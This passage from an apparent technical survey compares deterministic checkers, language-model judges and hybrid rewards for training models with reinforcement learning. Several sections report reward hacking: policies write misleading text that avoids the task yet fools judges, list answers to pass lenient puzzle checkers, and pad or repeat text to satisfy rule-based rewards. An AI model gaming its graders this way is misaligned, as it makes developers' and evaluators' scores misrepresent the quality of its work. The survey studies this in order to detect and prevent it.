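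Huang and colleagues found no exploitation when they trained with xVerify-3B-Ia, a trained verifier that outputs a verdict without reasoning first. The reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They suggest that an answer is less likely to mislead a verifier that doesn't write out its reasoning, but xVerify also differs from the fine-tuned verifier in size and training data.

### When the gold-standard judge is fooled too

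*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reasoned before scoring answers to open-ended requests with judges that didn't. The judges that didn't reason did badly. Because these requests have no answer key, a large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold-standard" judge and defined what counted as a good answer.

The gold judge scored answers on a scale from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples for smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of these judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning before giving a score, and were then trained with reinforcement learning on their scores. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three policies for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests. If the gold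 score falls while the training score rises, the policy has exploited the small judge.

The next table shows how closely some of the judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) and how the gold judge rated the resulting policies.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.72 | low |
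| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 85.94 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 89.34 | high |

Policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Among the reasoning judges, one that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning was easier to exploit than one that averaged 200, and both were easier to exploit than the 8B judge in the table, which averaged 982.

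The policies' answers show that they exploited the last two judges, despite the high gold scores. Those scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B judge and found that the policy consistently avoided the task and wrote text that misled the judge into giving a high score. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target this behaviour didn't stop it.

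The same answers also misled GPT-4.1, which compares answers in pairs on the Arena-Hard benchmark. In creative writing, this small policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The policies trained from the two other base models scored much lower on that benchmark.

A high gold score therefore shows only that the gold judge rated the answers highly. The small judges had learned to reason like the gold judge, so they may have shared its weaknesses, and a policy that exploited a shared weakness would score well with both. GPT-4o could have been exploited in the same way in the mathematics experiment, but benchmark accuracy, which doesn't depend on a judge's rating of quality, also collapsed. Open-ended tasks have no comparable benchmark, so a person has to read the answers to check their quality.

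### Policies exploit deterministic checkers too

Persuasive wording doesn't sway a deterministic verifier, but a policy can exploit whatever the verifier doesn't check. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains and must find a rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker ran the submitted rule and tested whether it labelled every train correctly. A list of the eastbound trains also passes this test, although it contains no rule.

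A stricter deterministic checker renames the trains and cars before it runs the rule. "Carries a red car" still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. Helff and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model once with each checker and measured the rewards from both checkers throughout. With the lenient checker, the two rewards separated around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero.

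Instruction-following rewards have a similar gap. Code can check a constraint such as "include exactly five numbers", but not whether the response answers the question. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained models with such a reward in five settings for *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. After training, the models met the constraints on 44.9% of prompts on average, up from 27.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of how well they answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, and it fell in every setting. The same pattern appears in three pairs of publicly released OLMo 3 models, compared before and after reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks that included verifiable instruction following.

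The code checked the constraints correctly, and its acceptances are false positives only because the developer also wants a useful answer. Yoon and colleagues tried to encourage useful answers by adding a bonus for responses that had a high likelihood under the original model given the request alone, but the policy exploited this too by writing repetitive, predictable text. Limiting the bonus to a middle range of likelihoods worked better. Constraint satisfaction then rose to 34.6%, and the quality rating was 4.59, slightly above its starting value.

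In both cases, the researchers needed a second checker to see the damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with an exactly computable true reward. A 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain, by citing the relevant facts, why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Code can work out which facts matter in each of the 124,416 possible situations.

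One deterministic reward tested only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 steps, this reward was 0.940, but the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised it to 0.871. The policy had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three determined the decision. The deterministic reward did harm in all ten replication runs, and in seven by more than two standard errors, but the size of the harm varied widely.

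A language-model judge did no such harm in the same task, and a policy trained with it did about as well as one trained on the true reward. However, the judge only identified which facts an explanation cited, and code computed the score from those facts.

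## Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

A judge that is often wrong can leave a policy worse than it was before training. Among reasonably accurate judges, however, the one that agrees most with a reference often doesn't train the best model.

### Where accuracy made a difference

To test whether more accurate rewards produce a better policy, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on DeepMath-103K, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. They used judges whose accuracy they had already measured on VerifyBench, their set of 2,000 human-labelled answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges at or below 81% accuracy left the policy worse than before training, and judges at or above 92% improved it.

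| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | J | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.22 | worse |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | worse |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | better |

These results don't locate a threshold, because none of the judges scored between 81% and 92%. They also don't fit the theory of random errors, which predicts that a judge with a J of 0.62 slows learning but doesn't reverse it. The weaker judges may have made errors that the policy could learn to trigger, or they may have been much less accurate on DeepMath's problems than on VerifyBench. Yan and colleagues blame biased rewards but didn't test these explanations separately.

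Su and colleagues compared three checkers on questions with long, free-form reference answers: the containment rule described earlier, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge, and a trained verifier with 7 billion parameters. To train the verifier, they had the large judge mark answers that a policy wrote during an earlier training run, then fine-tuned the smaller model on those 160,000 verdicts. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training with each checker, as a range over three training algorithms.

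| Reward (0 or 1) | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Containment rule | 56.5% to 58.5% | 24.2% to 26.3% |
| 72B judge | 61.6% to 62.7% | 26.6% to 30.3% |
| Trained 7B verifier | 62.0% to 63.0% | 27.3% to 29.1% |

The small verifier trained policies about as well as the 72B judge it had learned from. Training with a 7B judge that lacked this fine-tuning produced a policy that scored 58.8% on mathematics, compared with 62.7% for the 72B judge, so here a better judge did produce a better policy. But the 72B judge also graded the test answers, which may have favoured policies trained on its own verdicts or the small verifier's. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (kappa above 0.86), which makes a large bias less likely.

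The gap between the rule and the verifier widened with more training data. As Su and colleagues increased the number of examples from 20,000 to 100,000, the policy trained with the verifier improved from 30.8% to 35.0% on the other subjects, while the policy trained with the rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. On mathematics, the policy trained with the rule improved from 58.2% to 63.1%, then dropped to 51.7%. Su and colleagues don't identify the cause, but in the longer runs this policy may have learned to exploit the rule by listing many possible answers.

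A much more accurate verifier can improve the trained model only slightly. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced trained verifiers that judged about 97% of a varied set of answers correctly, compared with 66% for Math-Verify. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the reward improved a policy by only 0.8 points. Much of the difference in accuracy comes from multiple-choice and text questions, which Math-Verify handles badly. On mathematics questions, Math-Verify was 86.7% accurate, 8 to 10 points behind the xVerify models. The policy can also adapt to Math-Verify by boxing its answers, which removes false negatives that a fixed test would still count.

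### Twelve judges and three frontier references

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes a much larger comparison, which took about 11,000 GPU-hours. The tasks were medical questions from HealthBench and legal and financial questions from PRBench, which also has a rubric for each question. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the medical questions, but only the 8B model on PRBench. They screened 52 models as judges and used 12 of them to provide rewards during training, ranging from small open models to the expensive Grok 4.20.

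The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as reference judges. They compared each training judge's verdicts on a fixed set of answers with those of the reference judges, then had the reference judges score the trained policies on different tasks. They averaged the results over the three reference judges.

Pairs of references agreed on 84.4% to 90.8% of 454 rubric criteria (kappa 0.67 to 0.81), and all three agreed on 81.5%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini agreed least often. One of them must be wrong whenever they differ, so their average error rate is at least 7.8%. Two experts checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no mistakes, but that result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The best training judge, Gemma 4 31B, matched the references on 86% of criteria, about as often as they matched each other.

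The next table shows each judge's F1 score and the HealthBench scores of the policies trained with it. F1 here combines precision and recall for verdicts that a criterion is met. The tasks include both hard and easier ones, and a dash means no completed run was available.

| Training judge | F1 against references | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
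| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.43 | – | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Ministral 14B | 0.70 | 0.41 | – | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 0.60 | 0.38 | – | 0.28 |
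| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the references much more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8B policy scored 0.37 when trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and 0.46 with Grok. The correlation between a judge's F1 and the 8B policy's score is 0.58, excluding the Qwen3 8B judge, whose runs failed. Most of this correlation comes from the weakest judges. Among the eight remaining judges with an F1 of at least 0.70, the correlation is −0.41. With so few judges, the negative correlation may be due to chance, but it doesn't support choosing the judge with the highest F1.

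Weak judges harmed small policies most. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the 8B policy still improved slightly, but the 1.7B policy's score fell from 0.29 to 0.03. The 1.7B policy's average response shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

Even judges with a high F1 made some small policies worse on this mixture of tasks. In 11 of the 19 runs with the two smaller policies, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the 1.7B policy's score on hard tasks rose from 0.08 to 0.21, but the weights in the mixed score imply that its score on the easier tasks fell from about 0.42 to 0.29.

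The Qwen3 8B judge had an F1 of 0.76 on the hard tasks, the same as Gemma 4 26B, but all three policies trained with it ended below their starting scores. It judged its own answers only when training the 8B policy, so self-judging can't explain all three failures. In the initial screening, it failed to return a verdict on 8.2% of criteria, more than any other chosen judge. This might have contributed, but the researchers did not find the cause.

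On PRBench, policies trained with most judges reached similar scores despite large differences in the judges' agreement. In finance, the policies trained with six of the eight judges scored 0.45 or 0.46, up from 0.23 before training. Training with GPT-OSS-120B (F1 of 0.76) produced a score of only 0.38, while training with Qwen3 Next 80B (F1 of 0.66) produced 0.45. By the end of training, most responses had grown close to the 5,000-token limit, which cut off 96% of responses in the GPT-OSS-120B run. That run's low score may therefore reflect truncated answers as much as inaccurate verdicts.

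### What the cheap judges do and don't establish

The researchers compared two inexpensive choices of judge with the best training judge in each setting, using the 8B policy. With Gemma 4 26B as the judge in every setting, the policy scored an average of 1.0 point lower on a 100-point scale than with the best judge. With the cheapest judge that agreed with the references on at least 80% of criteria, it scored 2.7 points lower on average, but 6.2 points lower on the mixed medical tasks, where it achieved less than half of the available improvement. Marking 1,000 medical tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6.

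The researchers picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well the policies trained with it performed, so a developer with a new task might not be able to identify an equally good judge in advance. They didn't train any policy with a reference judge because it would have cost too much. The experiment shows that a cheap judge can match more expensive ones in the training pool, including Grok 4.20, but not that it can match Claude, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5.

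The researchers did not repeat the runs under controlled random seeds, so a difference of a few points between judges could come from chance. The policies were all Qwen3 models, trained without an effective KL penalty. If the references share weaknesses with the training judges, a policy could also fool both, as happened with the gold-standard judge.

An exploratory analysis compared how well several measures of agreement predicted the trained policies' scores. With the Qwen3 8B judge again excluded, the choice of judge explained 25.5% of the variance in scores beyond the effects of policy, domain, task difficulty and reference. Accuracy alone explained 16.5%, F1 11.9%, and consistency across repeated calls only 0.2%. When the analysis covered only 8B policies but included the failed Qwen3 8B judge, the choice of judge explained 43.4%. No single measure explained more than 4.3%, so none of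 them captured what made that judge fail.

### Changing the format of the verdict

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the format of a judge's verdicts while keeping the judge model the same. They did this with two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the more capable GPT-OSS-20B, and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. In the standard format, the judge wrote a critique and then answered true or false for one criterion. GPT-OSS-120B scored the trained policies on two test sets per subject, giving 16 comparisons for each change of format. Zhang and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy separately by comparing their verdicts with the combined verdicts of three stronger models.

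The first change replaced the judges' true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced a higher test score in 10 of the 16 comparisons. If the format made no difference and the comparisons were independent, ratings would score higher in 10 or more of them 23% of the time, so the overall result is weak evidence that ratings work better. The results differed greatly between the two judges.

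| Judge | Settings where ratings raised accuracy | Test scores that ratings raised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 of 4 | 7 of 8 |

Training improved most consistently where measured accuracy fell. But the two accuracy figures aren't fully comparable, because a rating one point off the stronger models' average counts as 90% correct, while a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong. The same scoring method probably helps explain why ratings also had higher agreement across five repeated calls in seven of eight settings.

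Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings work better because they distinguish more finely between answers. With true-or-false verdicts, 26% to 38% of pairs of answers to the same question earned identical rewards, and ratings reduced this share in every setting. But another of their results shows that ties alone don't determine how well the trained model performs. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing critiques, the share of tied pairs rose from 34.8% to 69.4%, and the share of groups in which every answer earned the same reward rose from 6.2% to 38.8%. After training, Qwen3-1.7B still scored 0.262 on HealthBench, compared with 0.261 in the standard format, and did equally well on the other medical test.

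The second change concerned the order of verdict and critique. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the best score or tied for it in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the weaker judge. A faulty critique may mislead a weak judge if it comes before the verdict. Asking for a verdict alone made repeated calls agree most often, but it gave the best score in only three comparisons, one of them a tie. A language model writes its output in order, so a critique written after the verdict can't influence it. The advantage of adding that critique must come from the different wording of the prompt or from chance.

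Worse judging did coincide with worse training results when the judge marked all criteria in a single call. Accuracy and repeated-call agreement each fell in seven of eight settings, and the trained policies scored higher in only six of 16 comparisons. The weaker judge became more lenient, especially on criteria near the start and middle of the list.

In their experiments with true-or-false verdicts in the standard format, replacing Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge raised seven of eight test scores, by 1.1 points on average. With ratings, it raised all eight, by 1.9 points on average. The more capable judge therefore helped, and the policy seems to have benefited more from it when the judge gave ratings. Some of the gain may be due to the test grader, GPT-OSS-120B, which comes from the same model family as GPT-OSS-20B.

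In a smaller check with a 7B policy and a 7B judge, using ratings gave higher scores on three of four tests, as did putting the verdict before the critique. Marking all criteria at once gave higher scores on two tests and lower scores on the other two.

### Why accuracy on a fixed test is an imperfect predictor

Accuracy and F1 usually count every verdict equally, but a rubric reward weights verdicts by their points, and GRPO then compares the rewards within each group. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care and 1 point each for two minor details. Answer X gives the advice but neither detail, and answer Y gives both details but not the advice. Judge A never recognises the advice but judges the details correctly. It gets five of the six verdicts right, yet it scores X at 0 and Y at 2, so GRPO would favour the worse answer. Judge B recognises the advice correctly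 but always marks both details as present. It gets only four verdicts right, but it scores X at 7 and Y at 2, so GRPO would favour the better answer.

| | Reward for X | Reward for Y | Correct verdicts | F1 | Advantage of X | Advantage of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 0.71 | 0.29 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | +1 | −1 |
| Judge A | 0 | 0.29 | 5 of 6 | 0.80 | −1 | +1 |
| Judge B | 1.00 | 0.29 | 4 of 6 | 0.75 | +1 | −1 |

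Judge A is more accurate than Judge B and has a higher F1, but it trains the policy to leave out the emergency advice. Judge B makes twice as many mistakes but produces the same update as a perfect judge. Counting correct verdicts doesn't reveal this difference, but comparing the advantages computed from each judge's scores with those from a trusted reference would. A judge that ranks every answer correctly can still train the policy slowly if its scores barely differ between answers, as the experiments on reward spread showed.

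The policy's answers also change during training, so a judge's accuracy on answers from before training can become outdated. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. That test didn't involve reinforcement learning, but they report a similar trend in a training run on medical rubrics. Among the criteria that a weak judge newly marked as met, the share of mistaken verdicts grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

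This may partly explain the success of Su and colleagues' small verifier, which learned from answers a policy wrote as it improved, including badly formatted ones. They did not compare it with a verifier trained only on a fixed model's answers, so the benefit of using answers from a changing policy is untested. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and separately testing whether a judge accepts answers designed to fool it.

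## When is a deterministic verifier the better choice, and when a judge or both?

A deterministic verifier is the better choice when code can express what the developer wants and accepts most of the policy's correct answers. When code can test only a small part of the goal, a judge has to supply the rest of the reward. Using both helps when the judge recovers many correct answers that the code rejects and accepts few wrong ones. A developer can check this with a few hundred labelled answers.

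### What to measure before choosing

NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing checkers for NeMo Gym, recommends starting with the narrowest rule that accepts every valid answer. Exact match comes first and suits closed sets of answers, such as multiple-choice letters. If that is too strict, the developer can ignore format differences, then allow a numeric tolerance, then compare answers symbolically. Graded similarity is for tasks where answers can be partly correct. The guide also advises testing near misses and valid alternatives. For the length question, "0.5 mm" would be a near miss and "50 cm" a valid alternative.

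A developer can then decide between code, a judge and a combination in six steps:

1. Describe a good rollout and mark which parts of the description code can test.
2. Have people label a few hundred of the policy's own answers, and calculate the rule's recall and false-positive rate.
3. Read the correct answers that the rule rejected, and repair the rule or the answer key where possible.
4. Run the candidate judge on the answers that the rule still rejects, and calculate both of its error rates there.
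5. Score the same answers several times, and compare the rerun noise with the reward spread on easy and hard prompts separately.
6. Estimate the cost and delay per training step.

The error rates in steps 2 and 4 need to come from the policy's own answers. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers that researchers had made by corrupting correct ones. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on answers that three language models wrote to hard-to-verify problems. It accepted 18.1% to 46.4% of the wrong ones, depending on the cut-off score for acceptance. The two tests may have used different cut-offs, but the gap is large enough that artificial mistakes are a risky substitute for real ones.

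Step 4 should also include answers with no content. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Llama-3-70B accepted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase as a correct answer 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. If a judge accepts none of 300 wrong answers, its true false-positive rate on answers of that kind is probably below 1%. All of these measurements need repeating during training.

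### When should a judge re-examine rejected answers?

One common combination runs the rule first and calls a judge only on the answers that the rule rejects. An answer earns the reward if either accepts it. Let $m$ be the rule's false-negative rate. Let $t$ be the share of wrongly rejected answers that the judge restores, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the rule itself accepts no wrong answers, the combination has

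$$J_{\text{both}} = (1-m) + mt - f$$

The rule alone has a J of $1-m$, so adding the judge raises J only if

$$f < mt$$

This condition is an original calculation from the definitions of the error rates. If the judge's errors are independent of the rule's, $t$ is the judge's ordinary true-positive rate. In practice, both may reject a correct answer written in an unusual form, which would lower $t$.

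The table applies the formula to four cases, assuming independence. The first case uses the MATH-500 error rates from the section on random errors. The next two use rates that Tao and colleagues measured on 750 answers to HardVerify-Math, and the last case is invented.

| Second checker | Rule's false-negative rate | Second checker's false-positive rate | Second checker's false-negative rate | J, rule alone | J, both |
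|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.896 | 0.65 |
| Trained verifier, HardVerify-Math | 31.6% | 6.3% | 50.5% | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Lenient reward model, HardVerify-Math | 31.6% | 46.4% | 8.3% | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Accurate judge, invented | 50% | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Adding the MATH-500 judge to a rule would raise J only if the rule missed more than 40% of correct answers. On HardVerify-Math, adding the trained verifier helps even though it misses half the correct answers, but adding the reward model hurts even though it finds 92% of them. Having few false positives therefore matters more for a second checker than having high recall.

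J weighs the two kinds of error equally, but their effects on training depend on how often the policy is right. For the invented case, the next table uses the formula for random errors to show how many rollouts GRPO would need relative to training with a perfect checker.

| Share of answers that are correct | Rule alone | Rule, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 37.5% | 2.6 | 1.3 |

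The judge halves the number of rollouts on moderately hard questions but more than triples it on the hardest, where even a 5% false-positive rate means it accepts more wrong answers than right ones. According to the formula, using the judge only on questions that the policy sometimes solves would avoid this, but this has not been tested.

The condition also doesn't account for reward hacking. In StudyBench, the physics benchmark, the rules missed about 70% of correct olympiad answers. A judge that accepted 90% of those would raise J unless it also accepted more than 63% of wrong answers. Chen and colleagues still kept the judge out of the training reward to avoid reward hacking, and used it only to score finished models.

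Requiring both checkers to accept an answer suits a deterministic verifier that is too lenient. It helps only if the judge lowers the false-positive rate by more than it lowers the true-positive rate. If Zhang's short unit-test suites rejected no correct programs, they accepted about 9% of wrong ones. Adding a judge that accepts 10% of wrong programs and rejects 10% of correct ones would then lower J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, from 0.91 to 0.89, so writing more tests is the better fix.

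Code can also leave an answer for a judge to decide. In *AutoVerifier* (2026), each code module returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", and a model judges an answer only if every module abstains. To build the modules, the method replays the current checker on 5,000 examples and groups its recurring errors. If a clear comparison would fix a group, it writes new code, audits it and tests it on past examples. Otherwise, it adds guidance to the judge's prompt. With this design, code could reject "2 m" when the key is "0.5 m", before a judge could wrongly accept it.

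### Letting a model rank answers within limits set by a rule

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, uses a rule to set a range of rewards and a model to rank answers within that range. Their model is AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model and not a prompted judge, though a judge's scores could serve the same purpose. The reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the rule rejects the answer} \\ 1-\beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the rule accepts it} \end{cases}$$

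where $u$ is the model's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 among answers with the same verdict. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. No rejected answer can outscore an accepted one.

Suppose exact match accepts only "0.5 m" among the eight answers to the length question. That answer gets a reward of 0.95, because the only answer in a range has a $u$ of 0. If the model ranks "50 cm" highest among the other seven and spaces them evenly, "50 cm" gets 0.05 and the lowest-ranked answer gets −0.05. The GRPO advantages are +2.63 for "0.5 m", −0.22 for "50 cm" and −0.53 for the lowest-ranked answer. The update still discourages the correct "50 cm", but less than exact match alone would, which gives it an advantage of −0.38.

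When the exact-match rule rejects all eight answers, the judge's scores alone determine the update. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so evenly spaced scores produce advantages from −1.53 to +1.53 however narrow their range. This provides a training signal where exact match alone would provide none, but it also means that the judge's ranking errors have as much effect when the scores are close as when they are far apart.

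Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems that the rule could verify easily, 2,000 that were hard to verify, or 1,000 of each. Each cell below gives average accuracy on four benchmarks graded by a rule, then average accuracy on two harder-to-verify sets graded by GPT-4o. The policy scored 48.2% and 47.1% before reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Easy to verify | Hard to verify | Mixed |
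|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 58.3 / 57.1 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.1 / 58.9 |
| Reward model | 56.4 / 54.6 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 55.1 / 54.0 |
| Prompted judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 58.1 / 62.5 | 55.6 / 54.5 | 58.0 / 63.3 |
| HERO | 62.0 / 66.3 | 56.8 / 56.5 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO scored highest in every column, but with mixed training data it led the prompted judge by only 0.8 points on both measures. Tao and colleagues averaged over several samples at test time but don't report repeated training runs, so a gap that small could be due to chance. The hard-to-verify problems were those on which the rule had rejected a model's answer. Some of those answers were probably wrong, so the set may include problems that are difficult to solve as well as ones with awkward answer formats.

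A simple weighted average of the two signals did much worse than HERO. Across three weights, it scored 55.9% to 58.7% on the rule-graded benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the rule alone and 62.0% for HERO. On HardVerify-Math, it scored 60.2% to 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the rule alone and 73.2% for HERO. Using the reward model alone was even riskier. In one run on hard-to-verify problems, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% by step 100 while the average reward kept rising.

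HERO also multiplies the rewards for each prompt by a weight that grows with the spread of the model's scores. Tao and colleagues report that this adds 1.2 points on the rule-graded benchmarks and 3.8 on HardVerify-Math. But as they write the formula, standard GRPO would cancel the weight when it divides by the standard deviation. So either HERO applies the weight after that division, or the reported gain is a difference between two equivalent runs.

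### When a rule is worse than an imperfect judge

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) argues for preferring programmatic checkers wherever they exist. Where researchers can't avoid using a judge, the paper recommends varying the judge's prompt and format, testing it on adversarial answers, and reporting how much its verdicts change. This advice is about evaluation, but it applies equally to rewards, as long as the program tests what the developer wants.

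*TruthRL* (2025) gives an example where a language-model judge worked better than a rule-based checker. It trains models to answer factual questions and to abstain when unsure. The policy trained with the rule-based checker abstained on the vast majority of questions. It made up answers to only 3.6% of them, but its overall truthfulness score was −3.6. The policy trained with the judge made up answers to 19.4% of questions and scored 37.2.

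False negatives from a deterministic verifier are a likely cause of excessive abstention. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A policy that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20 by always answering. If the verifier rejects 30% of the policy's correct answers, the average falls to 0.42 − 0.58 = −0.16, and the policy gets more reward by never answering. If the policy could not abstain, the same false negatives might only slow learning.

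### What judging costs in time and money

A judge's effect on training time depends mostly on how the developer runs it. In *Silence the Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o as a judge with a rule on two mathematics datasets and three sizes of policy. Training took 1.7 to 2.2 times as long with the judge. For the 4-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, one pass through the data took 1,412 minutes instead of 651. But they simulated a limit of two judge calls per second and report that each call took one to two minutes. They attribute 58% to 63% of training time with the judge to these delays, although switching to the rule reduced training time by only 41% to 54%.

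A judge that runs on the developer's own hardware can be much faster. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, running on a separate graphics processor, to judge each search step. Training took 11.7 hours on five processors with the judge and 8.8 hours on four without it, an increase of 33% in time and 66% in processor-hours.

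Paid judges can also be affordable, and they can add little delay when their calls run alongside other work. Wang and colleagues paid about $1.80 per training step for GPT-5 to judge up to 1,024 trajectories in Agent World Model, with negligible delay. At that rate, judging one of their longest runs (96 steps) would cost about $170. A developer can make fewer calls by asking a strong judge only about uncertain cases. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sent 92 to 276 of the 1,536 comparisons in each batch (6% to 18%) to DeepSeek-R1.

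A deterministic check can be slower than a judge. In *JURY-RL* (2026), checking the most common answer to each of 128 questions with formal proofs in Lean initially added about 200 seconds to a 100-second training step. A 72-billion-parameter judge added about 80 seconds for the same number of answers. The delay from Lean shrank later in training, as the system could reuse more stored results.

Running code can be slow too. *RollPacker* (2025) describes training in which scoring took nearly 22% of the time, because the system waited for programs that ran until a fixed time limit and then received no reward. RollPacker records the longest time any correct program has needed on each test, so it can stop programs that are likely to fail before they reach the limit. It also runs the judge on the same processors as the policy, because a processor reserved for a 7-billion-parameter judge used only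 about 22.6% of its computing units on average.

### Mathematics with an answer key

For numerical answers, a well-configured rule is usually enough. In experiments by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, policies trained with the rule beat those trained with GPT-4o by 5 to 8 points on GSM8K, where answers are plain numbers. On MATH, which has more complex expressions, the smallest policy scored 3 points higher with the rule than with GPT-4o, but the two larger ones scored 24 and 15 points lower. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with the rule scored below the 0.6-billion-parameter one, so the 24-point gap may partly reflect a failed run.

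When answers include expressions, intervals or words, the developer should first improve the rule's parsing and then test whether a second checker satisfies $f < mt$. A trained verifier with few false positives is a better candidate for this second checker than a lenient general-purpose judge. The gain from adding one can be small. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model report from the Chinese company StepFun, found that model-based verifiers beat plain Math-Verify by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps on science and mathematics tasks.

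### Data extraction

Code can check most extracted data field by field. NVIDIA's guide distinguishes between output that must equal a reference and output that only needs the right structure. An invoice needs both checks, since a record can be valid JSON and still contain the wrong total. For a supplier that appears under several names, the guide recommends storing the accepted names with the reference answer instead of letting a program replace words with synonyms.

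A judge is useful only for fields without a fixed form, such as a summary of the payment terms. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* divides criteria between code and a judge in this way for tasks with images. Its judge receives only the text it needs and no images. In an audit, these measures reduced false positives on failed responses without making the scores less accurate. The method also prevents minor successes from offsetting a critical failure, such as a wrong total on an invoice.

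### An agent that changes a database

The main reward should come from comparing the database before and after the rollout. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, requires every such check $R$ to satisfy

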